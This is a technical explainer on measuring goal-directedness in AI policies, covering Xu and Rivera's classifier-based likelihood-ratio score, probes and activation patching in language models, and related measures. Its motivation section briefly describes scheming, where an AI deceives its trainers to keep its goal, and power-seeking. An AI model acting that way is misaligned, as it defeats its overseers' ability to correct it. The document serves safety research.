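# Classifiers that estimate goal-directedness from a policy's internals, and the confounds they can pick up

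## Policies, reward functions and classifiers that read them

A goal-directedness classifier is a statistical model that estimates how much a decision-making system resembles one that pursues a goal. Xu and Rivera (2024) describe how to build one in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. They generate two batches of policies, which are rules for choosing actions. For the first batch, they draw goals at random and solve for a policy that achieves each one well. For the second, they use a less goal-directed method, in the simplest case picking actions at random. They then train a classifier to tell the batches apart and run it on systems it has not seen. A system scores high if the classifier groups it with the first batch. They tried this on small artificial decision problems, a taxi game and a fine-tuned language model. Whether the score measures goal-directedness depends on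 which differences between the batches the classifier uses.

Such a score is wanted because several arguments about dangerous AI apply only if the trained system pursues a goal. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal its developers did not intend and pursues it capably in new circumstances. In scheming, a system deceives its trainers so that they don't change its goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) adds power-seeking and hoarding resources, which are useful for achieving almost any goal.

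According to Xu and Rivera, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others expect any sufficiently capable AI to come close to maximising some consistent utility function (a number for each outcome, higher for better), while Nora Belrose, Quintin Pope and others reject this. Xu and Rivera also cite a 2016 finding that one common kind of deep network behaves like a bundle of short, fairly independent paths. If the computation inside networks is that shallow, they reason, long chains of search towards a goal would be hard to fit in. This evidence is indirect, and a way to measure goal-directedness itself would be better.

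### A two-room example

This section's vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. A toy problem from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) is enough to introduce most of it.

A simple example has an agent and two rooms, 0 and 1. The *state* is the room the agent is in, and it starts in either room with equal probability. It has two *actions*, "go to room 0" and "go to room 1", and it stays put if it chooses the room it is already in. A *transition* is the step from one state to the next that follows an action. Here the actions always work, but in general transitions can be random. States, actions and transitions together make a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, where "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

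A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. With two states and two actions there are four: always go to room 0, always go to room 1, stay where you are, or swap rooms at every step. (A policy may also give probabilities of actions, but these four are deterministic.)

A *reward function* attaches a number to each state or transition. The *discount factor*, written γ, makes later rewards count for less: a reward one step later counts γ times as much, two steps later γ² times, and so on. In this example γ = 0.5. Suppose the agent gets 1 for every step that ends in room 1. Then "always room 1" collects 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which adds up to 2. An *optimal policy* is one that collects the largest expected discounted total, and for this reward function "always room 1" is the only one. Other reward functions pick out other policies:

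| Policy | 1 for ending a step in room 1 | 1 for changing rooms | 1 for every step, whatever happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always room 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Always room 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Stay | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Swap | 1 | 2 | 2 |

### Every policy is optimal for something

The last column of the table shows a problem with defining goal-directed behaviour as behaviour that maximises a reward. If the reward is constant, all policies score the same, so all of them are optimal. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this sort of reward a degenerate solution of no practical use.

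Banning constant rewards does not help much, because Skalse and colleagues prove that for any policy in any MDP, some reward function makes that policy optimal. Their proof uses a reward of 0 for every action the policy would take in a given state and −1 for every other action. No total can be higher than 0, and the policy gets 0. If the policy is deterministic, it is the only optimal one. So even a policy made by rolling dice to choose an action in each state maximises a reward function, the one that penalises every action the dice did not select.

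The same ambiguity exists in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) shows that a given policy is optimal under a set of reward functions rather than a single one.

"Maximises a reward" therefore doesn't distinguish one policy from another until someone restricts or weights the reward functions. In the two-room example, suppose reward depends only on where a step ends, with r₀ for room 0 and r₁ for room 1. "Always room 0" then collects 2r₀ and "always room 1" collects 2r₁, while "stay" and "swap" both average r₀ + r₁. Unless the two rewards are equal, which is the constant case again, "stay" and "swap" can never be optimal, so the phrase now distinguishes them from the two "always" policies.

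But the restriction can also exclude real goals. A shuttle bus is supposed to go back and forth between stops, and nobody would call it aimless for doing so. Choosing which rewards count is partly a judgement about which goals count, and we can't derive that judgement from a theorem.

Xu and Rivera mostly weight reward functions instead of excluding some of them. Their score is roughly how many times more likely a policy is to result from drawing a reward function at random and finding an optimal policy for it than from drawing a policy at random. Tailor-made reward functions can still be drawn, but each is one among very many. They also try sparse reward functions, which assign reward to only a few states or transitions, reasoning that a reward function that can be specified briefly is a better candidate for a goal.

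### Policies that are neural networks

Each policy in the two-room example is a list with two entries. The MDPs that Xu and Rivera used have ten states and four actions, so each policy is a list of ten actions, and there are 4¹⁰ possible policies, a little over a million. A language model has far too many possible inputs to list an action for each, so its policy is a trained neural network that computes the action from the state.

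A policy's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes, layer by layer, while processing a given input. A *probe* is a small classifier or regressor that researchers train on those activations to predict something they care about.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a typical case in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, navigate to a goal square on grids of up to 15 by 15 cells, written out as text. At selected points in the prompt, they recorded the network's activations, a vector of 2,880 numbers at each layer. They gave a probe these numbers and the coordinates of a cell, and trained it to classify the cell's contents as wall, open floor, the agent or the goal. On 11-by-11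 grids, a linear probe, which can only take weighted sums, was right 39.1% of the time, and a small two-layer network was right 75.7% of the time. The activations seem to encode the cell's contents in a form that weighted sums mostly miss. But a more flexible probe can also compute more of the answer itself, so its higher accuracy doesn't necessarily give a better picture of what the network encodes.

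### Behaviour, representation and use

Someone who calls a network goal-directed may be making any of three claims.

The weakest claim is that the system's behaviour is well described as maximising some suitably restricted reward. This is in the spirit of Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", on which we may attribute beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it, and there is no further fact about whether it really has them. A thermostat meets this standard in a modest way. So does a policy for the two rooms that consists of a slip of paper reading "in room 0 go to room 1; in room 1 go to room 1". This policy maximises the reward for being in room 1, although no reward is written on the slip.

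A stronger claim is that something inside the system represents the goal or the reward. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) contrast the thermostat with the philosopher Jerry Fodor's view that having a goal requires an internal representation of it. Researchers usually test for such a representation with probes. The flexible probe of Arghal and colleagues recovered between 83% and 99% of goal squares, depending on grid size, though it also tended to label neighbouring squares as the goal. In a thin sense, this shows that the network represents the goal. But the prompt stated the goal square, so its position had to enter the network. Finding it in a middle layer shows that the information got that far, but not what the network does with it.

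A system that pursues a goal can also look aimless from outside if its internal map of the environment is imprecise. On average, 57.9% of the model's moves that were wrong on the true grid were optimal on the grid the probe decoded. Arghal and colleagues infer that a good share of the failures come from an imprecise map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The model had only four moves to choose from, so some of that agreement would arise by chance, and the share of failures the map explains is probably lower than 57.9%.

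The strongest claim is that the network uses the representation to choose its actions. Testing this causal claim requires changing the activations and checking whether the action changes too. The standard method is activation patching, which overwrites activations from one input with those from another. In preliminary experiments, Arghal and colleagues patched in activations from grids where the goal or the agent was in a different place. Patching a single layer at the prompt positions they had probed had almost no effect. The model's choices shifted only when they patched every layer at once, and only at the tokens (units of text) that spell out the grid or at the token just before the answer. Patching every layer at the grid tokens is close to showing the model a different grid. So although there is decent evidence that this model has the representation, these experiments don't show that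 the model uses it at the positions the probes read.

Sen Sharma and colleagues got further in a different setting. They gave a coding model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, prompts that listed several small programming tasks, and looked for an encoding of the task it was about to start. They found one in the outputs of 122 attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. When they transplanted this encoding from a Python program into a C++ program, the model wrote the same operation in C++ up to 96% of the time. A record of upcoming tokens would not transfer this way, because the tokens differ between the languages. However, performance stayed largely intact when the researchers cut those 122 heads off from the task description, and fell sharply only when they cut off a wider set of 250, so the model evidently has other ways of getting this information.

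Their results also somewhat weaken the argument from short paths. The network has 64 layers and the sub-goal becomes readable only after about layer 40, which leaves too few layers to pass it from token to token for long. Yet the encoding persists well beyond 30 tokens. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps re-reading the task description and comparing it with the code written so far. When they changed what the wider set of heads read from the task description midway, the model switched to the substituted task about 94% of the time, which supports this explanation. A shallow computation can apparently sustain pursuit of a goal if it runs again at every step. The experiment does not show whether it can also search far ahead for a plan, or whether training gives a network goals of its own, since these sub-goals came from the prompt.

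The classifier approach does not fit neatly with any one of these claims. Its training labels record whether a policy came about by maximising a reward, and the definition behind them is openly in the spirit of Dennett, but in the language-model experiments its inputs are activations. If the classifier succeeds, that shows that policies with different origins differ internally in some detectable way. It does not show that the difference is a representation of reward, let alone that the network acts on one.

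### Two measures that start from behaviour

Other researchers have tried to measure goal-directedness without examining a policy's internals. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) applies Dennett's intentional stance almost literally. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random.

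Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side, and that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Suppose cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1. The model of a cheese-seeking mouse makes the probability of each move proportional to $e^{\beta u}$, where $u$ is what the move yields and β says how reliably the mouse acts on its goal. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it nearly always gets the cheese. For a single choice among $n$ options the measure is

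$$\text{MEG} = \max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\beta(\text{action}) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

with the average taken over what the mouse really does. The best fit is β = log 2, which predicts exactly 80%. The average log-probability is then −0.50, against −0.69 for coin-flipping, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. Where nobody knows the goal, MacDermott and colleagues take the best score over a whole class of utility functions.

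The triviality problem also arises here, because every deterministic policy gets the top score if the class includes utility functions over the system's own actions. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining utility over other variables, such as the states the system reaches, and they mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative. They accept that we would therefore learn little from measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text output. The method also requires running various policies in the environment, and it may become intractable in large environments.

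Everitt and colleagues have a different worry: a system may fail at a task because it cannot do it or because it does not try, and task scores lump the two together. They define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and compute it as

$$GD = \frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{performance at full use of capabilities} - \text{random performance}}$$

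A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, even if that was not very well. The full-use performance in the denominator is hard to determine, so they estimate it from subtasks. In one task, a language model must build the tallest two-block tower it can from three to five blocks, using a measuring action that returns noisy heights. They first test how accurately the model estimates a single block's height as a separate task, then simulate the towers it would build with errors of that size. To take invented figures, if random stacking gave 15 cm, the simulation 18 cm and the model's real towers 16.5 cm, its score would be 0.5.

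Most of the eight models tested in March and April 2025 scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger job than when it was the only job. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat. Those models are long out of date, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the distinction between being unable to do a task and not trying to applies to any model. The test covers only goals stated in the prompt, not goals a system picked up in training, which are the subject of the arguments about misgeneralisation and scheming.

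Both measures need a candidate goal, or a class of them, and an environment in which to observe the system. Once trained, a classifier that computes a score from a network's activations needs no candidate goal for a new system. But its training doesn't specify which features of the activations to use, so it may well sort networks by a confound, some other property that happened to differ between its two groups of training networks.

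## Goal-directedness defined as a ratio of two probabilities

To produce their training policies, Xu and Rivera define three sampling methods, which they order from least to most goal-directed:

1. *Uniform policy sampling* (UPS) picks a random action in every state, which makes all deterministic policies equally likely.
2. *Uniform reward sampling* (URS) draws a random reward for every transition (or every state), uniformly between −1 and 1, and then takes a policy that is optimal for those rewards. The width of the range doesn't matter, because doubling every reward leaves the optimal policies as they were.
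3. *Uniform sparsity sampling* (USS) does the same with fewer rewards. It draws a number k between 1 and the number of transitions, gives random rewards to k randomly chosen transitions, and leaves the others at or near zero.

UPS follows the same procedure with all rewards set to zero. Every policy is then optimal, so sampling an optimal policy is the same as sampling from all policies.

The goal-directedness score of a policy π is how many times likelier π is under URS than under UPS:

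$$G(\pi) = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{URS})}{P(\pi \mid \text{UPS})}$$

A score of 1 means that maximising a random reward is as likely to produce the policy as picking a policy uniformly at random. A policy that is never optimal scores 0. The highest possible score is the number of possible policies, which a policy would get only if it were the only optimal policy for every reward function.

The ratio has two sparse variants. USS/UPS compares the pursuit of a few rewards with chance. USS/URS estimates how sparse the policy's reward is likely to be, assuming the policy maximises some reward.

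### From a classifier's output to the score

The denominator of G is easy to compute, because under UPS every policy has a probability of one over the number of policies. The numerator is the share of all reward functions for which π is the optimal policy, and nobody can check every reward function to find it.

Counting how often π turns up in random draws doesn't work either, except in tiny problems. The ten-state problems have roughly a million policies, and a policy with a score of 10 has a probability of about 1 in 100,000 under URS. Ten thousand random reward functions would probably not produce it even once. Small changes in reward can also change which policies are optimal. In Xu and Rivera's example, an agent earns a high reward by going from A through B to C, and has two equally good routes from A to B. A minute change to the rewards on one route rules out half of the optimal policies.

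So they estimate the reverse probability. Flip a fair coin, and sample a policy by URS if it lands heads and by UPS if it lands tails. Given the policy, what is the probability p that the coin landed heads? By Bayes' theorem,

$$p = \frac{\tfrac12 P(\pi \mid \text{URS})}{\tfrac12 P(\pi \mid \text{URS}) + \tfrac12 P(\pi \mid \text{UPS})} = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{URS})}{P(\pi \mid \text{URS}) + P(\pi \mid \text{UPS})}$$

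The probability of tails, 1 − p, has the same denominator, with P(π | UPS) on top. Dividing one by the other cancels the denominator:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{URS})}{P(\pi \mid \text{UPS})} = G(\pi)$$

Estimating p is an ordinary classification problem. One generates many policies by each method, labels them, and trains a classifier to output the probability of the URS label. An output of 0.5 converts to a score of 1, and 0.8 converts to 4. The training set must reflect the equal priors, because if it had three URS policies for every UPS policy, p/(1−p) would be three times too high.

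According to *Discriminative versus Generative Approaches to Simulation-based Inference* (2025), particle physicists have known for many years that a classifier's output gives a likelihood ratio this way. They have the same difficulty, because their simulators readily produce examples but give no formula for how probable each one is.

The score p/(1−p) is very sensitive to small changes in the classifier's output p when p is near 0 or 1. For example, an output of 0.99 gives a score of 99, and an output of 0.999 gives 999. Cranmer, Pavez and Louppe (2015), in *Approximating Likelihood Ratios with Calibrated Discriminative Classifiers*, therefore recommend a separate calibration step. If a classifier's output always rises with the true ratio, it ranks examples correctly even when the outputs are wrong as probabilities. The calibration step then measures how often each output level occurs in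 each class and uses the ratio of those frequencies instead of p/(1−p).

### The two rooms again

The two-room problem is small enough that we can calculate G exactly. The four policies are again "always room 0", "always room 1", "stay" and "swap", but each transition now has its own reward. Staying in room 0 or room 1 earns a₀ or a₁, and leaving it earns b₀ or b₁. The four rewards are drawn independently from between −1 and 1. The discount factor γ approaches 1, so only the long-run average reward per step matters.

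Any policy for two rooms eventually stays in room 0, for an average of a₀, stays in room 1, for an average of a₁, or alternates between them, for an average of m = (b₀ + b₁)/2. An optimal policy ends up in the cycle with the highest average, so it is "always room 0" if a₀ is highest, "always room 1" if a₁ is, and "swap" if m is.

"Stay" is optimal only if the two rooms give exactly equal rewards (a₀ = a₁), and the probability of drawing such a reward is zero. Otherwise, an agent in the worse room should move, because the reward lost in a single crossing is negligible over a long enough future. A reward of 0 for staying and −1 for leaving makes "stay" optimal, but it is one of these zero-probability cases.

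"Swap" is optimal when a₀ and a₁ are both below m. For a given m, each is below it with probability (1 + m)/2, so both are with probability ((1 + m)/2)². Averaging over m gives

$$P(\text{swap} \mid \text{URS}) = \frac{1 + 2\,\mathbb{E}[m] + \mathbb{E}[m^2]}{4} = \frac{1 + 0 + \tfrac16}{4} = \frac{7}{24}$$

The 1/6 is the variance of m. A single reward between −1 and 1 has a variance of 1/3, and averaging two of them halves it. The two "always" policies each get half of the remaining 17/24, or 17/48. "Swap" gets slightly less because an average of two rewards is less often extreme than a single reward.

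| Policy | Probability under URS | Probability under UPS | G | Ideal output p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always room 0 | 17/48 | 1/4 | 17/12 ≈ 1.42 | 0.586 |
| Always room 1 | 17/48 | 1/4 | 17/12 ≈ 1.42 | 0.586 |
| Stay | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Swap | 7/24 | 1/4 | 7/6 ≈ 1.17 | 0.538 |

The best possible classifier labels "stay" as UPS and every other policy as URS. It correctly labels all the URS policies and the quarter of UPS policies that are "stay", so its accuracy is (100% + 25%)/2 = 62.5%.

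The other usual measure is log loss, the average of −log(probability given to the correct answer). A classifier that always outputs 0.5 has a log loss of log 2 ≈ 0.693. With the ideal outputs, the loss is 0.678 on the "always" policies, 0.690 on "swap" and 0 on "stay". These policies make up 29/48, 13/48 and 6/48 of the examples, so the lowest possible loss overall is about 0.597.

A loss of 0.597 would look mediocre to anyone who didn't know it was optimal. In realistic problems nobody knows the optimal loss, and *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) gives this as one reason the loss of such networks is hard to interpret directly.

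The example also shows why accuracy isn't enough. A classifier that outputs 0.1 for "stay" and 0.9 for the other three has the best possible accuracy, but the scores it implies are 9 where the true values are 1.17 and 1.42. Its log loss is 0.93, which is worse than guessing, so log loss would reveal the problem here.

A subtler error comes from giving the classifier too little information. If its only input is whether the policy stays put in room 0, it can't distinguish "stay" from "always room 0". The ideal output then corresponds to a score of 17/24 for both, halfway between their true scores of 0 and 17/12. This classifier would be perfectly calibrated for its one feature, but not for whole policies. Cranmer and colleagues prove that reducing an example to a single number leaves the ratio unchanged if that number strictly rises or falls with the ratio. A feature picked by hand may not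 meet this condition.

### Policies that are only nearly optimal

Xu and Rivera point out that real agents are never exactly optimal for any reward function of interest, so a definition that counts only optimal policies would give most agents a score of 0. They therefore add a step to URS and USS. After drawing the reward function, they draw a tolerance ε between 0 and 1 and sample a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best possible, for instance by stopping its training early.

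The paper's summary of the procedure describes it slightly differently, as sampling an ε-greedy policy, which takes the best action most of the time and another action with probability ε. This isn't quite equivalent, because how often a policy errs doesn't determine how much reward it loses. On a narrow ledge, a policy that rarely errs may still fall far short of the best reward because a single random step can lose everything, while on flat ground a policy might err at every step and lose almost nothing.

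With either version, "stay" no longer scores 0. Suppose staying in room 0 earns a reward of 0.80, staying in room 1 earns 0.78, and swapping earns less. Starting from a random room, "stay" averages 0.79 per step, only 0.01 below the optimum. Counting it seems right, since a slightly imperfect reward-maximiser might well behave this way. But a wide tolerance also weakens the distinction that the score is meant to draw. If it is wide enough, every policy qualifies for every reward function and all four scores are 1. Somebody therefore has to choose the tolerance, and the definition doesn't favour any value. For policies too large to solve exactly, Xu and Rivera replace this step with ordinary training on the sampled reward, which introduces other confounds.

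### Classes that are too easy to separate

The classes overlap heavily in the two rooms, but in larger problems a classifier may be able to tell reward-maximising policies from random ones almost every time. Its outputs are then close to 0 or 1, where the conversion to G is least reliable.

Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this the density-chasm problem, in which the classifier labels almost every example correctly but estimates the ratio poorly. They measure the gap between two distributions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio over examples from one of them, in units called nats. In their experiments, the problem appears at around 20 nats.

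One demonstration in the paper uses two bell curves, one a million times narrower than the other, and a classifier of exactly the right form with a single parameter to fit. Even with 10,000 samples, the fitted value was far from correct. The error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially, so more data helped very little.

The small decision problems fall below the threshold of 20 nats. The gap between URS and UPS in the two-room example is 0.29 nats. With ten states and four actions, no distribution over policies can diverge from uniform sampling by more than log(4¹⁰) ≈ 13.9 nats. But this maximum grows with the number of states, and with a hundred states it is 139 nats. The threshold is a rough empirical figure from other kinds of data, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

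Xu and Rivera propose to cross the gap in two steps:

$$\frac{P(\pi \mid \text{USS})}{P(\pi \mid \text{UPS})} = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{USS})}{P(\pi \mid \text{URS})} \times \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{URS})}{P(\pi \mid \text{UPS})}$$

One classifier learns to separate USS from URS, another learns to separate URS from UPS, and the product of their ratios is the score. One suggested further step in between is *uniform value sampling*, which draws a random value for every state (the future reward an agent can expect from there), then a reward function consistent with those values, then an optimal policy for that reward function. Another is to draw a random path through the states and then a reward function that makes this path optimal.

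Rhodes and colleagues use the same idea with any number of steps, but they construct the intermediate datasets themselves. They blend pairs of samples, one from each end of the chain, in gradually changing proportions, so that neighbouring datasets are always hard to tell apart. With discrete data, they splice the samples instead. For policies, this could mean taking the actions in some states from an optimal policy and the rest from a random one. Xu and Rivera's chain has no such control over the spacing, and it works only if URS lies between the other two. In the ten-state problems, their classifiers couldn't learn to separate USS from URS at all, so that classification task was too hard rather than too easy.

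Even well-spaced chains have a weakness. Each classifier trains only on its two neighbouring datasets, but computing the product means applying all of them to the same policy, which may be unlike anything some of them trained on. Rhodes and colleagues didn't find this to be a problem in their experiments, perhaps because their classifiers shared most of their parameters. However, *Classification Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that the method fails on datasets more complicated than MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and that small errors in the separate ratios can accumulate into a large one. A possible remedy is multinomial logistic regression, a classifier with more than two classes, which *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) uses. Here, one classifier would train on UPS, URS and USS policies together, and the ratio of any two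 of its outputs would give the corresponding score.

The chain also fails in the two-room example because "stay" is impossible under URS but possible under USS. If the only non-zero reward is a penalty for leaving room 0, staying in either room loses nothing, so "stay" ties with "always room 0". If leaving either room carries a penalty and staying is worth exactly 0, "stay" is the only optimal policy. Averaging over k from 1 to 4, and splitting ties evenly, "stay" has a probability of 1/24 under USS. Dividing this by its UPS probability of 1/4 gives a direct USS/UPS score of 1/6, whereas the chain gives infinity times zero, which is undefined.

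Worse, if USS/URS alone is the measure, the policy that never moves scores highest of the four. This result depends on the exact zeros and on γ approaching 1, so it shouldn't be given too much weight. But it does show that policies don't steadily become more goal-directed as rewards get sparser, and with no rewards at all, the sampling is the same as UPS.

### Agents, devices and the length of programs

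The definition has two close relatives, both of which compare a policy with something more demanding than dice.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, also start from Dennett and also use Bayes' theorem with equal priors. Their question is whether an *agent* or a *device* better explains an observed sequence of moves. They describe an agent by the goal it optimises, and a device directly by a rule from inputs to outputs. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "keep the temperature near the target" and "if it is too cold, heat" are about equally simple. The probability that the system is an agent is

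$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{moves}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

where $M_g$ is the probability of the moves averaged over possible agents and $M_d$ is the same average over devices. The formula has the same form as the one for p, so $M_g/M_d$ plays the part of G.

The experiments used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each agent had the goal of reaching one of the balloons and made errors at some unknown rate. Each device chose a move based on its last move and the type of cell in front of it, which allows 4²⁴ different deterministic rules. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were more than 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. When it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough, the odds were nearly 100,000 to 1, because a longer path provides more evidence even if it is inefficient. Running in circles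 for 25 steps gave odds of over 200 million to 1 in favour of a device. Following the walls also overwhelmingly favoured a device, while random moves favoured one only mildly, with a probability of 0.92.

The circling policy best shows how the two definitions differ. In the two rooms, this policy is "swap", and its G of 7/6 makes it slightly more goal-directed than chance. Orseau and colleagues could easily describe it as a device. Part of the difference is that they allow only balloons as goals, while URS allows a reward for circling. The baseline also matters. UPS is pure noise, so any regularity that reward maximisation tends to produce will raise the score, even if a trivial reflex would also produce it. A set of simple devices is a stricter baseline. Xu and Rivera describe UPS as a rough approximation to the device mixture and concede that the original seems more elegant. However, UPS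 is very easy to sample from, and a classifier needs no explicit list of goals and devices when scoring.

The other relative is a proposal by Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, which measures everything by the length of computer programs. Write K(x) for the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x. Then

$$g(\pi) = \sup_{U,M}\left(\min_{\pi'} K(\pi') - K(U,M)\right)$$

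where U is a utility function, M is a universal computer that fixes the agent's prior beliefs about its environment, and the minimum is over policies π′ that achieve at least as much expected utility as π does. In words, a policy is agentic if it does well at a goal that is short to state but takes a long program to achieve. Suppose 50 bits are enough to state the goal and beliefs, and no program under 1,000 bits does as well as π. Then g(π) is at least 950. Kosoy interprets g as "how many of the bits needed to describe" a policy contribute to its agency.

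This reduces the contribution of tailor-made rewards to about zero, because a utility function that just rewards whatever π does has to contain a description of π, and the two lengths cancel. G still includes such rewards but gives them little weight.

No general procedure can compute K, let alone search over all utility functions and all universal computers. Also, g can't exceed the length of the policy's own program, up to a constant, so a brute-force search that fits in a few lines of code would score low however well it achieved its goal. Kosoy expects to need a different complexity measure eventually. In the two rooms, g is uninformative because all four policies are trivially short.

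MacDermott and colleagues describe their measure, MEG, as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one. This would also fairly describe log G, but MEG uses the one goal that best fits the behaviour, while G averages over goals drawn at random.

### How far the score depends on the choices behind it

G depends on the environment, the distribution of rewards and the discount factor as well as the policy, and changing any of these can change whether a policy counts as goal-directed. Xu and Rivera's definition permits rewards on states as well as on transitions. In the two-room example, if reward depends only on the room where a step ends, which rules out "stay" and "swap", the scores become 2, 2, 0 and 0. "Swap" goes from somewhat goal-directed to not at all goal-directed, although its behaviour is the same.

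The sign of the rewards can matter too. URS gives the same result whether rewards lie between −1 and 1 or between 0 and 1, because adding a constant to all of them doesn't change which policy is best. Under USS, the rewards that make "stay" optimal are all penalties, so excluding negative rewards lowers the sparse score of "stay" from 1/6 to 0.

Xu and Rivera report that in less structured MDPs, where actions had random outcomes, optimal policies were distributed roughly uniformly. They sampled 10,000 reward functions, and the most common optimal policy appeared between one and three times. Counts this low can't rule out large differences in probability between individual policies. But if the distribution is close to uniform, G is close to 1 for every policy in these MDPs, no matter how consistently an agent pursues its reward. A low score may therefore mean only that optimal policies in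 that environment have no distinctive pattern.

The motivation for averaging over rewards is also open to some doubt. Xu and Rivera argue that a policy which is good for many reward functions can generalise across tasks, and they connect this with retargetability, which means that a decision-maker can be given a different goal and will pursue it instead. But a fixed policy does the same thing whatever the reward is. "Always room 0" scores 17/12 because many random rewards favour room 0, and it would stay there if the reward moved to room 1. Retargetability seems to be a property of the procedure that turns rewards into policies, which G doesn't measure.

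For the same reason, we can't tell from the score how a policy works. Half of all policies drawn by UPS in the two rooms are "always room 0" or "always room 1", and they score 17/12 even though they were drawn at random. A planner that computes the best route and a lookup table with the same entries have the same G. Orseau and colleagues accept this consequence of Dennett's view. They mention the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which plays at a high level without any search. The network only reacts to the board, yet "it wants to win" is a far simpler description of it than a list of its weights. That description may be enough to predict moves, but it leaves out much of what we'd need to judge whether a system would look for new ways to reach its goal after someone blocked the old ones.

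### Whether short-sighted policies score low

One objection to the definition is that a policy could maximise a reward and still be harmless because it looks only one step ahead. Xu and Rivera give what they call a loose argument that such *myopic* policies will tend to have low scores. Suppose a policy is myopic in some state, taking the action with the highest immediate reward. If that action is also optimal in the long run, its immediate reward must be very high. But then, they say, many other policies that take the same action there are also optimal for the same rewards, so the policy's probability under URS is low.

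The argument doesn't hold as stated. When every transition has a separate random reward, ties almost never occur, so a given reward function normally has only one optimal policy. Other policies may choose the same action in that state, but to be optimal they must also choose the optimal action in every other state. Every policy, myopic or not, shares its action in a given state with many others. A low probability under URS doesn't imply a low score, because the probability under UPS may be just as low.

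The conclusion is partly true, but for a different reason. In each of the two rooms, a completely myopic agent (γ = 0) compares two random rewards and takes the larger. It is therefore equally likely to stay or go, and each of the four policies has a probability of 1/4, exactly as under UPS. The same holds in larger problems if every action has its own independent reward. When scored with the G from the table, which assumes far-sighted optimality, these agents average 1, the same as random policies, while policies drawn by URS average 1.34.

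On average, myopic agents score lower than far-sighted ones, but three quarters of them still score above 1, because in two rooms the short-sighted and far-sighted choices are often the same. The result also depends on computing G with a high discount factor. Xu and Rivera mention this condition for their own evidence, giving 0.9 as an example. With γ near 0, URS and UPS coincide and every policy scores 1, so a classifier would have nothing to learn.

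## Traits of reward-maximising policies in small decision problems

A goal-directedness classifier can only work if reward-maximising policies look different from random ones. Xu and Rivera argue that if the two sampling methods produce different distributions of policies, high-scoring policies will tend to have "distinct internal 'features' of reward maximization" that rarely arise by chance. Part of this is true by definition. If the distributions differ, some policies are more likely under one method than the other, and the score G is itself a feature that separates them. The claim is more informative if the separating features are simple enough to describe and relate to pursuing a reward. Xu and Rivera looked for such features in ten-state problems.

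### The ten-state experiment

They generated 10,000 random MDPs, each with ten states, four actions per state and a discount factor of 0.9. Transitions were deterministic, and every state had at least one *self-loop*, an action that leaves the agent where it is. For half of the MDPs, they drew random rewards and computed an optimal policy with standard software. For the other half, they picked the policy's actions at random. They ran the comparison with both URS and USS rewards.

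Xu and Rivera trained logistic regression classifiers, which convert a weighted sum of their inputs into a probability, and neural networks with three layers, 64 units wide. They tried three sets of inputs, none of which included the rewards.

The raw set contained the policy's ten actions, the MDP's full transition table and the discount factor, which in principle fully describe the policy and its environment.

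A deterministic policy in a deterministic MDP must eventually return to a state it has already visited, after which it repeats the same loop forever. For each starting state, the loop set's inputs were the number of steps before the policy enters its loop and the length of the loop. If a policy goes from A to B, from B to C and from C back to B, then starting from A it enters the loop after 1 step, and the loop has length 2. Xu and Rivera expected an optimal policy to travel to a rewarding region and then circle there, so they thought longer journeys and longer loops might be signs of reward maximisation.

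In the last set, the classifier received the total number of *out-arrows*, which are the states directly reachable from the states the policy visits. It also received a yes or no for whether the policy takes a self-loop at each state.

Self-loops were the best predictor, followed by out-arrows and distance to the loop. Policies with more self-loops were more likely to be random, and policies with more out-arrows were more likely to be reward maximisers. Xu and Rivera say this matches what they expected "with weak confidence". They show the accuracies in charts and state only one figure, a gain of about 0.01 to 0.04 from combining features.

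This gain is probably small because all of these features largely measure how much the policy moves around. The distance to the loop plus the length of the loop is the number of different states the policy visits from a given start, which is 1 exactly when the policy takes a self-loop at that start. In that case, the out-arrows also come from only one state.

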